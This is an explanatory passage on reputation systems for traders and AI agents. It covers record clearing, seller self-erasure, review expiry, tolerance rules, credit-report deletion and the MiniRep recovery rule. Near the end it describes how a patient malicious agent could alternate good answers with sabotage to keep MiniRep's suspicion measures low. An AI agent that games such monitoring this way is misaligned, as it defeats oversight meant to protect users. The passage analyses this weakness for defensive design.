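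Honest agents cooperate with anyone who has no mark. Strategic agents maximise their own payoffs, so they always defect when old because they have no future to protect. When young, they may cooperate to keep a clean record. If the marketplace clears a mark with probability ρ before the next meeting, a strategic young agent cooperates with an unmarked partner only if

h × [(1 − ρ)bq − (b − 1)] > (1 − h) × ℓ.

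Here h is the chance that the partner is honest, and q is the chance that the next partner will cooperate with an unmarked agent. The agent gains b − 1 by cheating an honest partner now, but it risks losing bq later. The right-hand side is the expected loss from cooperating with a partner that defects. If clearing is certain, the left-hand side is negative, so every strategic young agent defects.

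The table shows the solution when b is 1.5 and 60% of agents are honest.

| Chance that a mark disappears | Strategic young agents that cooperate with an unmarked partner |
|---|---|
| 0% to 22% | 100% |
| 30% | 74% |
| 40% | 29% |
| 45% or more | 0% |

A little clearing does not reduce cooperation here because the mark was a stronger deterrent than necessary. Beyond that point, cooperation collapses quickly. When the temptation to cheat is larger, the model can have two stable outcomes, one in which all strategic young agents cooperate and one in which none do. Clearing then makes the cooperative outcome harder to reach.

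### Sellers that erase their own bad reviews

Clearing records does more damage when the seller chooses which ones to erase. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a firm that can erase any review for less than it costs to supply good quality, for example by offering an unhappy customer a gift card. Some firms are honest, always supplying good quality and never erasing reviews, and others are opportunistic. Customers see the remaining reviews, but not how many the firm has erased or how long it has been in business.

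An opportunistic firm still has some reason to supply good quality. Since it erases its bad reviews, customers can distinguish it from an honest firm only by the number of good reviews, and it earns none by cheating. If every firm were opportunistic, this incentive would disappear. A firm with the best possible reputation would have nothing more to gain, so it would cheat and erase the review. Customers would expect this and stop trusting long records, so firms would have no reason to build them.

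Even when some firms are honest, a good name is worth very little to a firm that expects to stay in business for a long time. Customers expect long-lived honest firms to have very long records, so they distrust short ones. An opportunistic firm must therefore supply good quality for a long time before it earns much, and at each step it could cheat, erase the evidence and keep the reputation it already has. Pei proves that if firms live long enough, an opportunistic firm's average profit per period is at most

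(1 − δ)c/δ,

where c is the cost of erasing a review and δ is the discount factor, which includes the chance of going out of business. If c is 0.2 and δ is 0.95, the limit is about 0.01, while a firm that customers fully trusted to supply good quality would earn 1. Honest firms with the same costs do no better, because they too start with short records.

Pei cites research in which 99.3% of eBay reviews were positive although many buyers were dissatisfied. Sellers may have erased complaints, or dissatisfied buyers may not have posted any.

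Erasure is just as damaging when players on both sides of a market have records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) finds that long-lived players almost never cooperate, however patient they are. Moderately long-lived players can sustain some cooperation if they lose less by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator. "Juniors" then cooperate until they have earned one good entry and become "seniors", who defect against everyone. When lives are longer, there are too many seniors for juniors to want to become one. In a related model, *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) finds that if players can erase their records, no cooperative equilibrium exists in which each player strictly prefers its own strategy.

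Sellers on ERC-8004 can't erase ratings, but they could pay reviewers to revoke them. Revoked ratings stay on record, so buyers, unlike Pei's customers, could count them and treat fifty revoked complaints as a warning sign. Honest corrections look the same, though, so a marketplace should separately record when an adjudicator has found a complaint to be false.

### When expiry keeps a market open

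Deleting true reviews can help if the marketplace controls when they are deleted and sellers' quality changes over time. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) models sellers whose quality is either good or bad and occasionally changes. Buyers learn a seller's quality only after paying and then leave an honest review.

Suppose a box of gloves costs $100 to make. It is worth $200 if the seller is good and nothing if the seller is bad, so buyers will cover the cost only if the seller has at least a 50% chance of being good. About once a year, each seller's quality resets, with a 30% chance of coming out good. The chance that a seller is good t years after a bad review is

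μ(1 − e^(−φt)),

where μ is the share of good sellers, here 0.3, and φ is the number of resets per year, here 1. The chance is 19% after one year and 26% after two, and it never exceeds 30%. Buyers who can see a bad review will therefore avoid the seller forever, however old the review is. Since every good seller eventually turns bad and gets a bad review, permanent records gradually empty the market.

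If the marketplace deletes bad reviews after a while and shows no good ones, buyers can't distinguish returning sellers from others without a record, so they judge the whole group by its average. The table shows the model's long-run result if each seller has four chances a year to sell a box.

| Bad reviews expire after | Sellers able to trade | Share of these that are good | Yearly gain per 100 sellers |
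|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 55% | 50% | $100 |
| 1 year | 39% | 60% | $3,100 |
| 18 months | 32% | 64% | $3,500 |
| 2 years | 27% | 66% | $3,300 |
| 5 years | 14% | 68% | $2,000 |
| Never | 0% | None trade | $0 |

If reviews expire in less than about five months, too many bad sellers return and buyers stop buying. If reviews last much longer than 18 months, many sellers that have since become good remain shut out of the market. Hiding old reviews also overcomes buyers' reluctance to be the first to try a low-rated seller.

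In such a market, good reviews must expire sooner than bad ones. If good sellers can display their reviews for a long time, the sellers without a record are worse on average, and buyers may refuse to deal with them. This early expiry is unnecessary if the average seller is worth buying from. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo extend the model to sellers that can improve their quality through effort, and the results hold if the effort required is small enough.

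The remedy works only if buyers can't see the deleted reviews. In the example, a buyer who found a ten-year-old complaint would still refuse to buy. A marketplace can hide old entries on its own website but not on a public blockchain.

Rating systems with limited memory can also improve how experts behave. *Bad Reputation with Simple Rating Systems* starts from an earlier finding that, with unlimited records, an expert may choose one action too often because it looks good to future customers, which can cause markets to break down. In the paper's model, simple ratings with limited memory work better than either full records or none.

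### Tolerance without deletion

A marketplace can also keep every entry but tolerate some bad ones. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) analyses a rule called GrimK, under which players stay in good standing until their records show K defections. Two players cooperate only if both are in good standing.

Suppose the marketplace wrongly records 1% of Brightline's honest orders as failures, and Brightline deals only with partners in good standing. If K is 1, Brightline will lose its good standing after 100 orders on average. Raising K to 5 extends this to 500 orders, but also lets a dishonest seller cheat four times and remain in good standing.

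Like Nowak and Sigmund's simple scoring, GrimK penalises players for refusing to cooperate with a known cheat. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2021), Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky show that if records also include what the partner did, players can sustain cooperation as long as they live long enough and errors are rare. Players in bad standing also have a reason to behave, because they can eventually return to good standing.

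Records of only a player's own actions are much less useful. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can support full cooperation only if a player gains less by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. Even then, either this difference must be large or the temptation to defect must be small. Otherwise, the only equilibrium that passes the paper's robustness tests is for everyone to defect. So if Brightline refuses to ship because the clinic hasn't paid, the marketplace should record the missing payment along with the refusal.

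### Why the models give different advice

The models reach different conclusions because they describe different kinds of deletion.

| Kind of relief | Who controls it | What disappears | Can a seller's quality change by itself? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clearing | An outside process | True marks, before anyone sees them | No | Less cooperation |
| Self-erasure | The seller | Any review it dislikes | No | Almost no return on a good name |
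| Fixed expiry | The marketplace | All reviews past a certain age | Yes | Trade can continue where it would have stopped |
| Tolerance | The rule for reading records | Nothing | No | Honest players survive some errors |

With random clearing or self-erasure, agents decide whether to cheat knowing that the evidence may disappear, so easier deletion makes cheating more attractive. In the main model of fixed expiry, sellers can't control their quality, so deletion can't tempt them to cheat. An old review in that model may also describe a seller that has since changed completely.

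AI agents could fit either description. Brightline's operator might cheat on purpose, or its model might improve through an update the operator didn't request. If the marketplace can detect the update, it can discount the entries from before it instead of guessing from their age. Expiry is more useful when changes go unnoticed, but records should still last long enough to make deliberate cheating unprofitable.

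### What happened with credit records

US credit bureaus delete true entries on a schedule. They remove Chapter 7 bankruptcies after ten years and traditionally remove Chapter 13 bankruptcies after seven. *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market* (Musto, 2004) studied what happened after the ten-year limit.

Credit scores rose substantially once the bankruptcy was removed from people's records, and they obtained more bank cards with higher total limits. The effect was strongest for those who were already more creditworthy. In the longer term, however, they had lower scores and missed more payments than their scores before the deletion had predicted. Musto calls the initial boost "spurious". The bankruptcies apparently still helped to predict repayment after ten years, though the additional credit may itself have put some borrowers in financial difficulty.

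*Bad Credit, No Problem* compares people whose bankruptcies left their credit reports after seven years with people whose bankruptcies stayed for ten. Deletion greatly raised credit scores and increased borrowing on cards and mortgages, but had no effect on employment or earnings. The study's explanation is that lenders rely mainly on credit reports, while employers have other information. By that reasoning, expiry would matter a great deal where buyer agents know little about a seller except its record. The employment finding may not hold everywhere, since Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo cite research in which changes to credit records had sizable effects on labour markets.

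False entries also have to be noticed before they can be corrected. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 consumers checked their reports from the three main credit bureaus. About one in five had an error that a bureau corrected after they disputed it, and about one in 20 had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan. In 2015, the commission followed up with 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved. About 70% still believed that their reports were wrong, though some of them may have been mistaken.

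AI agents have an advantage over people in catching false entries. Most people seldom read their credit reports, but Brightline's operator could have software compare the agent's reputation record with its delivery logs every day. The operator could then dispute a false entry before many buyers had acted on it.

### MiniRep's recovery rule

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets agents win back influence after suspicious behaviour. In the tests, ten agents answered the same question and the system combined seven of the answers, giving more weight to agents with better records. Software also checked each answer for errors and signs of manipulation.

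If the software flags an answer, MiniRep restricts the agent for three tasks and cuts its vote to a fiftieth or less of its usual weight. It also updates several measures of suspicion. One rises by 0.55 with each flag, to a maximum of 1, and normally shrinks by 10% with each acceptable answer. An answer counts towards recovery if the software doesn't flag it and its quality is no more than 0.05 below the group's median, on a scale from 0 to 1. After three such answers in a row, each further one shrinks the measure by an additional 20%.

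Ten good answers after a flag therefore reduce this measure to 7% of its starting value, compared with 35% without the recovery rule. A poor answer resets the count. An unreadable answer uses up one task of the restriction but doesn't change the count or the measures of suspicion, so an agent can't lower those measures by submitting nonsense and waiting.

Restricted agents still answer every question, so they keep producing evidence about themselves, unlike a seller that buyers avoid. The rule would be harder to use in a marketplace, because sellers don't all perform the same task and the marketplace would have to pay for test orders.

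The rule is lenient towards repeat offenders. An agent needs three good answers after one flag before MiniRep stops treating it as suspicious, and only four after many flags in a row, because the measures have upper limits. Other parts of its record, such as its average quality, recover more slowly, but a patient attacker could still alternate between good behaviour and sabotage. EscRepVote, the reporting system described earlier, instead makes each false report harder to offset than the last.

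In tests with three malicious agents, MiniRep answered 62.0% of mathematics problems correctly, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. Its lead on programming tasks was only 0.2 percentage points. The tests compared complete systems, so they don't show how much the recovery rule contributed. In some tests, agents behaved honestly for 30 tasks before attacking, but the results don't show how well the rule would work against agents that repeatedly switched between honesty and attack.

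### Keeping a record without using it forever

Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann (2026), in *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice*, argue that keeping a record and acting on it need separate justifications. Courts may need to keep a conviction on file, but it doesn't follow that every later employer or parole board should be able to use it. They also distinguish forgiveness, which presupposes that the person did something wrong, from exoneration, where the record of a wrongful conviction should be corrected.

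They propose four rights for people with criminal records:

- Institutions should normally give older records less weight.
- People should be able to seek a new assessment if they have changed, even if the old one was accurate.
- Conclusions drawn from a record, such as "high risk", should expire unless someone reassesses them.
- Some decisions should have a time limit after which institutions can't use the record at all.

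Fenwick and colleagues point out that software could follow such limits more reliably than people can. A developer can program it to drop a classification on a set date, whereas a judge can't forget a conviction on command. A marketplace with an append-only record could archive the original verdict for investigators and stop counting it in the seller's score after two years. But independent buyers could still look up the verdict and hold it against the seller unless the marketplace controlled access to the archive.

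Their argument concerns people, and only some of it applies to software. People can change with time and experience, so a crime committed 15 years ago may be a poor guide to what someone will do today. There is no comparable reason to expect an AI agent with the same model, instructions, tools and memory to improve just because a year has passed. But if its operator has replaced the model, a week-old entry may already be out of date. Evidence of a change, such as a new configuration passing the test the old one failed, is therefore a better reason than age to disregard a bad record.

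The argument that one act shouldn't define a person's whole life rests on the value of that life to the person living it, so it gives no clear reason to restore a program's score. But it may apply to the program's operator, particularly a one-person business that could lose its income because of an old mistake. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in some circumstances, to have personal data erased. Companies and software have no such rights under it, but an entry about an agent run by a sole trader could count as personal data, which could be a serious problem for a registry that can't delete anything.

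The practical arguments for forgiveness apply almost unchanged to software. Fenwick and colleagues warn that a prediction of risk can help bring about what it predicts by shutting people out of jobs and housing. A seller that every buyer refuses is in a similar position. If buyers will never return, its operator has more reason to rename it than to fix the fault.
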